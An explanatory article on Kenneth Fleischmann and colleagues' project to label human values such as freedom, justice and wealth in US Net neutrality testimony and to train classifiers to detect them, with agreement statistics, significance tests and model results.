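# Kenneth Fleischmann's research on automatically identifying human values in text

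## The project, its material and its measures

Kenneth R. Fleischmann researches information ethics, the study of moral questions about information and the technology that handles it. Between 2009 and about 2020, he and colleagues in the United States, Taiwan and Japan studied how people appeal to human values, such as freedom or justice, when they argue a case in writing, and whether a computer program can learn to recognise those appeals. They labelled sentences by hand, then trained programs on the labels. Their main material was 102 statements that witnesses prepared for US government hearings on Net neutrality, the principle that companies selling Internet access should not discriminate between kinds of lawful traffic. They later studied Japanese newspaper editorials about nuclear power.

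### People and chronology

The research grew out of PopIT, a larger University of Maryland project formally titled *Scalable Computational Analysis of the Diffusion of Information Technology Concepts*. The idea for PopIT came up at a Thanksgiving dinner in November 2006, and the US National Science Foundation funded it in September 2007. Its members wanted to know how individuals' opinions grow into concepts that a whole technology field accepts, and they planned to study this partly by analysing text with computers. Fleischmann was responsible for the part on values.

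Douglas Oard, a specialist in information retrieval (the science of finding and sorting documents by computer), led the project with Fleischmann and worked on the values research from its first paper to its last. An-Shou Cheng, Fleischmann's doctoral student at Maryland, labelled all 102 statements sentence by sentence and later moved to National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan. Emi Ishita joined PopIT as a visitor from Japan, worked on the first classifiers (programs that learn from labelled sentences to label new ones), and later led the study of the editorials while at Kyushu University. Yasuhiro Takayama, of Tokuyama College in Japan's National Institute of Technology, was the main author of the team's most accurate classifier and built a simpler one whose workings people can inspect. Yoichi Tomiura of Kyushu University co-authored the work on both classifiers and the later Japanese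 work.

Fleischmann, Oard and colleagues set out the plan in *Automatic classification of human values* (2009), a four-page paper whose subtitle describes applying "computational thinking to information ethics". Three papers followed in 2010. *Values of Stakeholders in the Net Neutrality Debate*, by Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues, began the analysis of the hearings. *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values*, by Cheng and Fleischmann, drew a new list of values from 12 older lists. In the third paper, Ishita and others tested standard classifiers. The full results of the hand labelling appeared in 2012, in Cheng's dissertation and in *The role of innovation and wealth in the net neutrality debate*, a journal article by Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues.

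From then on, the work emphasized automatic classification. Takayama, Tomiura and colleagues (2014) reported a classifier designed for the task in *A Word-Scale Probabilistic Latent Variable Model for Detecting Human Values*. Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues (2015) examined which words such a program associates with which values in *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*. A 2019 paper proposed a three-stage process for labelling the Japanese editorials. The last paper in the series, *Cost-Effective Learning for Classifying Human Values* (Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues, 2020), examined when it is worthwhile to have two people label the same sentence.

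### What counts as a value

Social scientists have used the word "values" for interests, duties, desires, needs and much else. Cheng and Fleischmann compared seven well-known definitions from 1951 to 2006 and found that they differed even on what kind of thing a value is. The psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz defined a value as a belief about which goals or ways of behaving are desirable. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn called it a conception of the desirable, and Hutcheon called it an operating criterion for action. Cheng and Fleischmann combined two of the seven definitions to describe values as "guiding principles of what people consider important in life", and the team used this definition from then on. The "guiding principles" come from Braithwaite and Blamey, and the rest comes from Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, who wrote about the design of technology.

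This definition is too broad for an annotator (a person who labels sentences with values) to use on its own, so the labeling depends almost entirely on the list of named values that goes with it.

The definition distinguishes values from attitudes. An attitude is a judgement about a particular object or issue, while a value is more abstract and durable and carries over from one situation to the next. A witness who opposes a certain rule for Internet providers has an attitude to that rule. If the witness appeals to freedom to explain the opposition, freedom is a value, and the same person might appeal to it again in an argument over gun registration. Cheng's (2012) dissertation, *Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, also separated values from norms, which prescribe behaviour in a specific situation, and from needs, which have a biological root.

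Programs for sentiment analysis usually decide whether a passage is favourable or unfavourable towards something. Fleischmann's annotators ignored that question and gave the label "freedom" to both a complaint about lost freedom and a celebration of freedom. Two witnesses can dislike the same rule for different reasons, and the value labels are meant to capture those reasons. The team also thought that values could help to explain sentiment. Templeton, Fleischmann and Boyd-Graber (2011) tested this in *Comparing values and sentiment using Mechanical Turk* by comparing people's values with whether they agreed with paragraphs for or against a topic. They found a statistically significant link for five types of value.

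All of this work defines values in terms of what people consider important, but annotators see only what those people wrote. The labels are therefore better evidence of how people argue than of what they privately care about. Cheng conceded that witnesses carefully polish their testimony, so it may contain values they want to convey as well as values they hold. Takayama and colleagues went further and treated a value as a private state that nobody can observe. On their account, the annotator gives an opinion about which values a statement reflects, and the program's task is to reproduce that opinion.

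### Why the team read texts

Most research on values relies on surveys. Rokeach asked people to rank a list of values by importance. Schwartz asked them to rate each value, which allows longer lists and does not force a choice between values that matter equally. Fleischmann and colleagues, repeating a point from the 2009 paper, granted that surveys have many strengths but listed four weaknesses. Respondents may not be fully honest, they may misremember, the people who choose to take part may differ from those who do not, and some populations are hard to reach. Cheng added that people may not know what their values are.

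The alternative was content analysis, in which people assign passages of text to categories by written rules and count the results. The texts already exist, so the researcher does not disturb the people under study. Old documents are as accessible as new ones, and a researcher who finds a mistake can relabel the passage, whereas a botched survey may have to be repeated. Rokeach himself had used the method to count favourable and unfavourable mentions of values in writings by Lenin, Hitler, the US senator Barry Goldwater and several socialists. He found that the socialists ranked both freedom and equality high, Hitler ranked both low, Lenin favoured equality over freedom, and Goldwater did the opposite.

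The main drawback of annotating text by hand is the labour. Annotators need training, they tire, their understanding of the categories can drift as they work, and two of them may read the same sentence differently. Takayama and colleagues pointed out that the work grows in proportion to the number of sentences, which was the practical reason for automating it. The programs were to take over only after people had settled the rules and labelled a good number of examples, because researchers discover during this early reading that their categories do not fit. Bengston, Webb and Fan had already used a computer to score 8,379 news stories for values about forests, but they wrote the scoring instructions themselves, while Fleischmann's team wanted a program that would learn from labelled examples.

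The team's stated motive came from design, where Friedman's approach, value sensitive design, takes account of human values throughout the making of a technology. It combines conceptual analysis, empirical study of the people affected and technical work on the system. Friedman and colleagues had found, for instance, that tools for managing browser cookies support privacy and that webcams in public places threaten it. Fleischmann and colleagues argued that developers usually mean well but may not produce software sensitive to users' values unless they understand those values. A program that could analyze large amounts of text would be one way to identify them.

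The Net neutrality statements are an odd fit for that purpose, since they came mostly from officials, companies, interest groups and academics addressing lawmakers, and few came from people speaking as ordinary users. Cheng's more immediate reason for choosing them was that earlier research on Net neutrality had dealt with engineering, economics and law, and had paid little attention to the values on either side.

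### The Net neutrality dispute

The dispute is over what network owners may do with other people's traffic. In 2005 a telephone company, Madison River, blocked its customers from calling through Vonage, a rival Internet service, and stopped only after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, intervened. The same year the FCC declared that consumers were entitled to the lawful content, applications and devices of their choice, and to competition among providers. In 2008 it ruled that the cable company Comcast had violated these principles by selectively blocking file-sharing connections. A federal appeals court decided in April 2010 that the FCC had not shown that it had authority to enforce the principles. In December 2010 the FCC adopted formal rules, the Open Internet Order, against blocking and unreasonable discrimination.

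Much of the argument was about money, particularly whether providers could charge websites and other services for access to their customers. Supporters of Net neutrality said that such charges would let providers favour their own services, stifle new ones and restrict free speech. Opponents replied that providers had paid for the network and were entitled to a return on it, that competition already protected customers, and that regulation would discourage investment. The debate continued long after the team had collected its texts. By the time Wood (2018) addressed a House subcommittee for the advocacy group Free Press, in *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood*, the FCC had repealed its ban on payments for priority.

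### The 102 statements

The statements come from hearings held by the Senate, the House of Representatives and the FCC in 2006, 2008 and 2011. Cheng found them through a commercial database of congressional documents and on official websites. She kept the opening statements and prepared testimony, and left out bills, supporting documents and anything available only as slides. Of the 102 witnesses, 55 favoured Net neutrality, 40 opposed it, and seven took no position or argued both ways.

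Supporters and opponents contributed similar amounts of text, with 4,891 sentences from supporters and 4,255 from opponents. The statements range from 10 to 658 sentences, and the longest makes up about 15 per cent of the opponents' text. Cheng counted 9,513 sentences in total and found at least one value in 7,873 of them, or 83 per cent. Takayama and colleagues gave a total of 9,890 for the same documents. They then dropped sentences whose boundaries did not match those of an automatic tool, very long sentences, and those containing only common function words. This left 8,660 sentences, on which they tested their classifiers.

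The team chose the sentence as the unit of annotation after some trial. At first the annotators worked on paper and marked passages of any length, from a clause to a paragraph, and the passages often overlapped. A program cannot easily learn from such labels. Cheng also judged that single words give too little evidence of what a speaker is appealing to, and that a label on a whole paragraph or document would not show how much of it appeals to a given value. A marked clause then became a marked sentence, and a longer passage became several marked sentences in a row.

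Annotators read each sentence in the context of its document and could label it with any number of the six values on the final list (freedom, honor, innovation, justice, social order and wealth), or none. The sentence "Consumers are entitled to access the lawful Internet content of their choice" received two, freedom and social order.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

If two trained people cannot agree on where a value occurs, there is little for a program to learn. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sentences on which both annotators made the same decision, but for a rare value this share is misleading. Two people who each scattered a label over 5 per cent of sentences at random would still agree on about 90 per cent of them, because both would leave most sentences blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

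κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of sentences on which the annotators agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The team calculated kappa separately for each human value. Cheng interpreted the results using a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect, but acknowledged that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

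For a classifier the team used three further measures, which treat one annotator's labels as correct. Precision is the share of the labels the program assigns that are right. Recall is the share of the right labels that it finds. A program can buy one at the expense of the other, by labelling only the obvious cases or by labelling nearly everything, so researchers combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1:

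F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an annotator labels 30 of 100 sentences with the value freedom, and a program labels 25, including 20 of the annotator's 30, the program's precision is 20/25, or 0.80, its recall is 20/30, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73. Kappa can be calculated from the same figures by treating the program as a second annotator. The two agree on the 20 sentences that both labelled and the 65 that neither did, so observed agreement (A) is 0.85. By chance, they would both apply the label to 7.5 per cent of sentences and both withhold it from 52.5 per cent, so chance agreement (E) is 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63.

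F1 ignores sentences to which neither the human annotators nor the program assigned the value, which is an advantage with this material. Honor, the rarest of the six values, occurs in 352 of the 8,660 sentences, so a program that never assigned it would be right about 96 per cent of the time but have a recall of zero.

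## Coding the Net neutrality testimonies by hand

Cheng arrived at the final list of six values on her third attempt. She began with an established inventory from psychology, found that two people could not apply it to testimony in the same way, and revised it until they mostly could. Her dissertation gives the agreement figures for each version.

### Schwartz's 56 items and the list of ten

The Schwartz Value Inventory groups its 56 items into ten types. The "security" type, for example, contains national security, social order, family security, cleanliness, health, a sense of belonging and the reciprocation of favours. Schwartz built the list from surveys in 20 countries. Cheng chose it partly because a list meant to be universal should have a category for anything a witness might say.

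Two annotators each had an hour of training and then labelled four testimonies, 226 sentences in all. Only 18 of the 56 items appeared in both annotators' labels. Seven of the 18 reached at least moderate agreement (kappa above 0.40): creativity, honest, equality, freedom, wealth, politeness and influential. One annotator found freedom in 41 sentences and the other in 15. The counts for "broad-minded" were 12 and 1.

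The inventory's fine distinctions cause less trouble in a survey than in annotation. A respondent can rate "freedom", "independent" and "choosing own goals" as equally important without deciding how they differ, but two annotators have to distinguish them in the same way. Using Schwartz's ten broader types would not have solved the problem, because the annotators often disagreed over values that belonged to different types.

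Cheng then removed the items that rarely or never occurred and merged those that annotators confused. This left ten values: wealth, power, innovation, independence, effectiveness, importance, law and order, nature, human welfare, and personal welfare. On the same four testimonies, the annotators reached at least moderate agreement on seven of the ten, with the highest agreement on wealth, at 0.77. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the annotators were labelling the same sentences again.

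The new list had a serious drawback because it merged seven of Schwartz's items, including equality, social justice, responsibility and national security, into "human welfare". A plea for equal treatment of small websites would have received the same label as a warning about foreign enemies. Cheng thought that equality, justice and responsibility might each matter in this dispute, so she went back to the literature for a list that treated them as separate values.

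### The Meta-Inventory

That list was the Meta-Inventory of Human Values. Cheng and Fleischmann compared 12 inventories, which ranged from a list of four work values to England's 66 concepts for studying business managers. Others dealt with consumers, workplace spirituality and the design of technology. Cheng and Fleischmann cited a complaint by Geert Hofstede, who studied organizational cultures, that every such list is its author's subjective selection from an undefined universe of values. To address this, they grouped similar items under one name and kept only the 16 values found in at least five inventories. For example, they counted "autonomy", "liberalism" and "choosing own goals" as freedom, which appeared in nine.

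The rule still left much to judgement, because someone had to decide which items were similar. Cheng and Fleischmann counted "informed consent", from Friedman's list for technology design, as a form of honesty. They found wealth in six inventories in their 2010 paper, but the dissertation raised the count to seven because Cheng now counted Rokeach's "a comfortable life" as wealth. The inventories were also not independent of one another, because one took items from Rokeach's. The rule favoured general values over those specific to technology, and it excluded privacy.

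Cheng tested the 16 values in four rounds, with longer training and stricter instructions. Each round used four randomly chosen testimonies, containing between 356 and 521 sentences. After the first round she dropped seven values, including competence, which one annotator had found in 63 sentences and the other in seven. She merged identity and achievement into honor. In the third round she tried adding effectiveness, which reached a kappa of 0.51, but she rejected it because it had done poorly on the list of ten. The table shows kappa for the values that lasted beyond the second round, except effectiveness. The last column is from a later check on 20 testimonies.

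| Value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | 20 testimonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Social order | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Wealth | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Freedom | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Honor (identity in round 1) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Justice | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
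| Responsibility | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Equality | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.13 | – | – |

In shortened form, the definitions of the six surviving values are:

- Freedom: absence of restraint or interference, the ability to make one's own choices, and the encouragement of competition.
- Honor: pride and belief in one's own worth or that of one's group, and accomplishments that others respect.
- Innovation: the capacity to create or discover things and ideas that advance knowledge or technology.
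- Justice: equal and fair treatment, protection of the weak, and fair distribution of resources, information and power.
- Social order: use of government, military or legal power to keep society stable or protect people from harm, and compliance with laws and norms.
- Wealth: an explicit concern with money, profit, market value or the efficient use of resources.

### What happened to equality

Cheng's rule was to keep the values that reached at least moderate agreement in every round. This favors values that two people can label alike, which are not necessarily the ones that matter in the debate. For example, net neutrality is a demand for equal treatment, and Cheng kept equality despite poor agreement in the first round because she considered it important. The annotators continued to confuse it with justice, and she dropped it after the third round. Her counts imply that both annotators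 applied the label to only three sentences in the first round, ten in the second and two in the third.

The concept remains in the final definition of justice, which begins with equal treatment. In effect, Cheng merged the two values, as she and Fleischmann had proposed doing with values that annotators confuse. The labels therefore no longer distinguish a demand for equal treatment from a demand for a fair settlement or for protection of the weak. Of the three concepts she had wanted to recover from "human welfare", only justice kept its own label.

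The kappas for rare values are also based on very few sentences. Honor's score of 0.86 in the third round came from about 13 sentences that both annotators had labelled, and it fell to 0.49 in the next round. Responsibility, which Cheng dropped because its scores were declining, was similarly rare in the first round, with 13 labels from one annotator and eight from the other.

### Agreement on the final labels

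To check Cheng's labels, a second annotator labelled 20 of the 102 testimonies, chosen at random. These contained 2,815 sentences, about 30 per cent of the material. Agreement was substantial for innovation, social order, wealth and freedom, and moderate for honor and justice. Cheng had trained two undergraduates while developing the list and reported agreement with the more consistent one, so another newly trained annotator might well agree less with Cheng.

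Justice had the lowest kappa, at 0.42, even though the two annotators made the same decision about justice on roughly 81 per cent of the sentences. That percentage follows from the published counts. One annotator applied the label to 696 sentences (24.7 per cent) and the other to 472 (16.8 per cent). By chance alone, they would both apply it to 4.1 per cent of sentences and both withhold it from 62.7 per cent, so chance agreement (E) is 0.668. Solving the kappa formula for observed agreement (A) gives:

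A = E + κ(1 − E) = 0.668 + 0.420 × 0.332 ≈ 0.807

Most of this agreement concerns sentences in which neither annotator saw any justice. The same counts imply that both applied the label to about 313 sentences and only one did to another 542. Both therefore saw justice in only 37 per cent of the sentences where at least one did. For social order, which they used about as often, the figure is 62 per cent. Justice is the hardest of the common values to label consistently, and its broad definition is a likely reason.

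### Supporters and opponents

Cheng compared the 55 supporters of Net neutrality with the 40 opponents using the Mann-Whitney U test. For each value, the test ranks all 95 statements by the proportion of each that invokes that value, then compares the two sides' average ranks. It does not assume that the proportions follow a bell curve. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sides did not really differ, and Cheng treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

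The percentages below, calculated from her counts, pool all the sentences on each side. The p-values come from her tests on whole statements.

| Value | Supporters' sentences | Opponents' sentences | p, all years | p, 2006 | p, 2008 | p, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 32% | 19% | <0.001 | 0.289 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Justice | 32% | 23% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.408 | 0.200 |
| Wealth | 33% | 42% | 0.003 | 0.029 | <0.001 | 0.085 |
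| Innovation | 12% | 12% | 0.097 | 0.530 | 0.032 | 0.310 |
| Social order | 28% | 32% | 0.235 | 0.403 | 0.842 | 0.145 |
| Honor | 3% | 4% | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.627 | 0.678 |

Supporters of Net neutrality invoked freedom and justice more often than opponents did, and opponents invoked wealth more often. These three differences would remain significant under a strict (Bonferroni) correction for testing six values, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Still, supporters appealed to wealth in a third of their sentences, slightly more often than to freedom or justice.

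The justice result is less secure than one would think from its p-value, because it depends on one person's use of the least reliable label. If Cheng recognised justice more readily in supporters' arguments, that could have created the difference between the two sides. She would usually have known which side a witness took, because the text makes it plain. If her disagreements with the second annotator were instead spread evenly across both sides, they would tend to make a real difference harder to detect.

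In 2006 the sides differed on justice and wealth. In 2008 they differed on freedom and wealth, and opponents also invoked innovation more than supporters did. In 2011 they differed significantly only on freedom. Supporters by then ranked higher than opponents on wealth, and Cheng described this reversal as significant, but her test gave a p-value of 0.085. The 2011 comparison involved nine statements on each side, and 13 of that year's 18 witnesses represented government, so it is weak evidence that the debate had changed. Showing a change between years would also require a direct test of the difference, because a significant result in one year and an insignificant one in the next do not establish it.

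The counts also do not show how differently the two sides used the same values. In testimony quoted by Cheng and colleagues (2012), Vinton Cerf of Google credited the neutral network with an "explosion of innovation". Kyle Dixon of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, an interest group, argued that a neutrality rule would undermine investment and innovation. Supporters of neutrality discussed freedom in terms of what the Internet allows individual users and innovators to do, while Brett Glass, who ran the Internet provider Lariat.Net, said the real threat to free speech was the elimination of competition.

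### Why the 2012 article found a difference in innovation

Unlike the dissertation of the same year, the 2012 article reported that supporters invoked innovation more and opponents invoked wealth more (both p < 0.05). In their 2015 paper, Fleischmann and colleagues repeated the article's finding that support for Net neutrality was positively correlated with valuing innovation, but the later labels they used for their own analysis show no such link.

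The article covered 28 testimonies, 12 from a Senate hearing in February 2006 and 16 from an FCC hearing at Stanford in April 2008. Fourteen of the witnesses supported Net neutrality, 12 opposed it and two were neutral. Cheng and colleagues had already labelled the same testimonies with Schwartz's 56 items in a pilot study, published as a conference paper in 2010. For the article, the team relabelled them with the list of ten. The dissertation used the six values and all 102 testimonies.

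The definition of "innovation" hardly changed between the list of ten and the list of six, so it is unlikely to explain the discrepancy on its own. The choice of testimonies probably mattered more. In the article, supporters invoked innovation in 125 sentences and opponents in 36. Across all 102 testimonies, the two sides invoked it at the same rate, and in the statements from 2008, the year that supplied most of the article's sample, opponents invoked it significantly more often. The annotators may also have applied the label differently, since they found innovation in about 7 per cent of the article's sentences and 12 per cent of the full set. Separating the two causes would require results for the original 28 testimonies under the final labels, which Cheng did not report.

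The article ended by suggesting that supporters think longer term, since innovation leads to future wealth, while opponents want profits sooner. However, little of the difference it was trying to explain remains in the larger set of testimonies.

The older list may also have hidden a difference. In the article, supporters and opponents each invoked "human welfare" in 229 sentences. Once justice had its own label, it distinguished the two sides, although here too the sample had grown. "Independence", the nearest equivalent of freedom on the list of ten, occurred in 239 of the supporters' sentences and 107 of the opponents', but this difference was not significant with so few witnesses. The most stable finding is wealth, which distinguished the two sides in the pilot's 2008 hearing, in the article's two hearings combined, and in the full set of 102 testimonies.

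Cheng and colleagues warned that they had fitted their list of ten values to the texts under study and that it might not suit other debates. The level of agreement between the article's annotators is also unclear. Its kappas for the ten values match those the dissertation attributes to four testimonies, but it reports that a second annotator labelled 12.

### Differences between groups of witnesses

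Cheng also sorted the witnesses by occupation: 38 government representatives, 34 people from interest groups, 12 academics, eight people from companies that provide Internet access and seven from companies that provide content or applications. Three people fit none of these groups. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the same ranking method to more than two groups, showed significant differences for social order (p < 0.001), honor (p < 0.001) and justice (p = 0.038).

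Government representatives invoked social order more than each of the other four groups did. The definition of social order covers laws and regulations, so this result is unsurprising for legislators and regulators, and it may reflect their job more than their personal priorities. Access providers invoked honor more than every other group did. Academics invoked justice more than government representatives (p = 0.005) and access providers (p = 0.011) did.

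Content providers invoked freedom more than access providers did (p = 0.008), and access providers invoked wealth more (p = 0.005). These differences may only reflect the divide between supporters and opponents of Net neutrality, since all seven content providers supported it and six of the eight access providers opposed it. The tests across all five groups also found no significant difference for freedom (p = 0.087) or wealth (p = 0.082), which is usually a reason not to compare pairs of groups.

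Comparing every pair of groups on every value took 60 tests. If the groups did not differ at all, about three tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance. Only three differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and all of them involve academics. Academics invoked social order less than government representatives did, and honor less than either access providers or interest groups did. The other differences are suggestions for further study, particularly where one person could shift the result for a group of seven or eight. Even a reliable difference may reflect strategy, since a company that opposes a rule has good reason to talk about investment whatever its representative privately values.

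## Training classifiers to assign the six values

### Early trials

The team began training classifiers before Cheng had settled on the six values. In *Investigating multi-label classification for human values*, Ishita, Oard and colleagues (2010) worked with the older list of ten values and the 2,294 sentences of the first 28 testimonies. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled sentences closest in wording to a new sentence and assigns it the labels most common among them. The best version used 25 neighbours and reached an F1 of 0.45 on sentences already known to carry at least one value.

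Ishita's dissertation (2019), *Text Classification in Practice*, describes a harder test on all 227 sentences of four testimonies, which four people besides the principal annotator had labelled. Measured against the principal annotator's labels, those four people scored between 0.39 and 0.70, and the classifier scored 0.31. The classifier assigned at least one value to every sentence, although the principal annotator had assigned none to 58 of them. It assigned "effectiveness" to 222 sentences, while the annotator had assigned it to 24. The classifier had been trained only on sentences that carried a value, and it applied a single cut-off score to all ten values. Ishita thought the single cut-off caused the problem and suggested a separate classifier for each value.

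Takayama, Tomiura and others took that approach in 2013, with the six final values and all 102 testimonies. The best of their standard classifiers was a support vector machine (SVM), with an F1 of 0.707. Naive Bayes, which treats each word in a sentence as independent evidence, reached 0.633. Because sentences contain few words, they also tried adding related words to the training sentences, drawn from a thesaurus and from words that tend to occur together in other texts on the same subject. In *Fundamental research to estimate human values in opinion texts of large collection*, the final report to the project's Japanese funder, Ishita (2018) wrote that this beat the plain SVM.

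In its simplest form, an SVM gives each word a positive or negative weight for a value, adds up the weights and assigns the value if the total is high enough. Takayama and colleagues considered addition a poor fit for values because some words are enough on their own to show that a value is present. If a witness demands "freedom", a dozen unrelated words in the same sentence should not outweigh that word, but they can when the weights are added together.

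### How a sentence can carry a value

Classifying texts by value is harder than classifying them by subject. An article about football will usually contain the word "football", but speakers often invoke a value through the terms of the dispute at hand, without naming it. Takayama and colleagues read the testimonies and found four ways speakers do this.

- A single word carries the value. "Protecting" customers invokes social order, and a sentence about who picks "winners" in the marketplace invokes both justice and wealth.
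- A pair of words carries it. "Good ideas" invokes innovation, while "idea" in "the first time that idea had been presented" invokes nothing.
- The sentence as a whole carries it. A witness who begins "I am one of the network engineers" and goes on to describe years of work on the Internet's protocols is appealing to honor, though no one word says so.
- The context carries it. "How do we continue this progress?" received the label honor because the sentence before it praised the nation's achievements.

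Their model handles only single words and pairs. They expected the other two cases to be minor but published no count of them. Cheng read each sentence in the context of its document, so some of her labels rest on evidence that the program never receives. Current systems are less restricted. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained transformers on 74,000 English sentences. These models process all the words of a sentence together, and Yeste and Rosso also tried adding a short stretch of context.

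### The latent value model

The latent value model first infers values for each word and then combines them. The word-level values are "latent" because they are not observed. Cheng labelled sentences, so the program has to infer which words account for the labels.

Each word receives one of 22 patterns: no value, one of the six values, or one of the 15 possible pairs of values. In preliminary experiments, a limit of one value per word did badly and a limit of three brought no improvement over two. Each word also has a switch, which is on if the previous word affects its value and off if the word counts by itself. For a sentence of words w₁ to w_N, with patterns x and switches y, the model is:

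y_n ~ Bernoulli(θ for the pair w_{n−1}, w_n)

x_n ~ Multinomial(φ for the word w_n), if y_n = 0

x_n ~ Multinomial(φ for the pair w_{n−1}, w_n), if y_n = 1

v = x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR x_N

The first line turns the switch on with probability θ. The next two lines draw one of the 22 patterns, using probabilities φ for either the word or the pair. The last line gives the sentence every value that at least one of its words has. The first word has no predecessor, so its switch is always off.

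Takayama and colleagues illustrated the last line with the sentence "Congress enact safeguards to preserve American consumers' longstanding freedom of Internet content choice". Suppose six digits stand for freedom, honor, innovation, justice, social order and wealth, in that order. "Safeguards" has the pattern 000010, for social order. "Freedom" and "choice" both have 100000, and every other word has 000000. The OR operation puts a 1 wherever at least one word has a 1, however many words have one, so the sentence gets 100010, for freedom and social order.

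The switch matters in a sentence warning that "global competitiveness" will suffer. The word "global" led the trained model to associate "competitiveness" with wealth, so it correctly identified the value of wealth even though the sentence doesn't mention money.

Before training, the model treats most words as carrying no value and not depending on the previous word. Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and γ, control these assumptions. A word that has not yet occurred carries no value with probability 1/(1 + γ), and its switch is off with the same probability. If α is small, a few examples are enough to override these assumptions.

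Training has to find word patterns that fit thousands of labelled sentences at once, and there are far too many combinations to check. Gibbs sampling avoids the full search by changing one word at a time. The program starts from some assignment of patterns and switches, removes those of one word, and draws new ones at random while holding everything else fixed. It then moves to the next word. For a word b that follows a word a, the probability of drawing pattern j with the switch off is proportional to

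[(C(a,b,off) + α₀) / (C(a,b) + α₀ + α₁)] × [(C(b,j) + β_j) / (C(b) + β₀ + … + β₂₁)]

The C terms are counts from the rest of the training sentences as they currently stand. C(a,b) is how often the pair occurs, and C(a,b,off) is how often it occurs with the switch off. C(b) is how often b occurs with the switch off, and C(b,j) is how often b has pattern j with the switch off. The α and β terms are the starting assumptions, all calculated from α and γ. The more often a word has a pattern elsewhere, therefore, the more likely it is to be given that pattern here. When the switch is on, the same formula uses counts for the pair instead.

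Any draw that contradicts Cheng's labels has a probability of zero. In the example, no word can be assigned wealth, because Cheng did not find wealth in the sentence. "Safeguards" cannot lose social order unless another word has it, but the word "freedom" could temporarily lose the value freedom, since "choice" also has it. Over many sentences, words end up with the values they regularly occur alongside. Takayama and colleagues ran 50,000 trials, discarded the first 30 per cent, and averaged over every third trial of the rest.

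For a new sentence, the program assigns each value whose probability is at least one half. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that each word carries a given value, the sentence's probability follows from the OR rule:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

One word with a probability of 0.9 is enough to assign a value, whatever words surround it. Weaker evidence adds up, so three words at 0.25 each give a combined probability of 0.58. The main difference from an SVM is that no word can count against a value.

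### Results on unseen testimonies

To test the model, Takayama and colleagues trained it on 101 testimonies, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this until each of the 102 had been the test document. This imitates the intended use, in which a researcher labels some documents and the program labels new ones. Each time, they chose α and γ again by trying out values on one of the 101 training documents.

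The table gives results for 8,660 sentences and leaves out the value honor, which no classifier handled well. The scores pool the labels for the other five values, so common values affect them more than rare ones.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 0.778 | 0.664 | 0.717 |
| SVM, words and pairs | 0.754 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Supervised topic model | 0.688 | 0.459 | 0.551 |
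| Latent value model, switch always off | 0.793 | 0.687 | 0.736 |
| Latent value model | 0.789 | 0.691 | 0.737 |

The supervised topic model treats a text as a mixture of topics and predicts the text's labels from their proportions. Its inventors built it for whole documents, and a sentence with only two or three words that express values provides little information for its predictions.

The latent value model beat the better SVM by a modest 0.02. The SVM was also a stronger baseline than the objection to adding word weights implies, because the single-word version used a second-degree polynomial kernel, which lets it account for combinations of words anywhere in the sentence.

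The switch, the part of the model designed to capture phrases such as "good ideas", contributed almost none of the gain. Without it the model scored 0.736, less than 0.001 lower. The switch had seemed more useful in an earlier experiment, where it raised F1 from 0.739 to 0.754. That experiment split the material by sentence, so the program could train on some sentences from a testimony and be tested on others from the same testimony. Witnesses probably repeat their own phrases, so word pairs would help in that setup but much less with a new witness.

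Takayama and colleagues nevertheless attributed the model's advantage over the single-word SVM to its treatment of neighbouring words. The results on unseen testimonies instead suggest that the advantage came from inferring values word by word and combining them with OR. Their significance test against the SVM with word pairs (z = 5.98, where 1.96 is the usual threshold) also comes from the experiment that split the data by sentence.

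### Comparison with a second annotator

An F1 of 0.737 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do, so Takayama and colleagues compared the model with a second annotator, who had labelled 20 of the testimonies. They trained the model on the other 82 and scored both against Cheng's labels for those 20. The published table mislabels the second annotator's columns "SVM"; Ishita's dissertation attributes the same six F1 scores to a human coder.

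| Value (F1) | SVM, all 102 | Latent value model, all 102 | Latent value model, 20 | Second annotator, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social order | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| Wealth | 0.739 | 0.765 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| Freedom | 0.704 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 0.722 |
| Innovation | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| Justice | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.627 | 0.546 |
| Honor | 0.275 | 0.363 | 0.162 | 0.461 |
| All six, pooled | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.722 |

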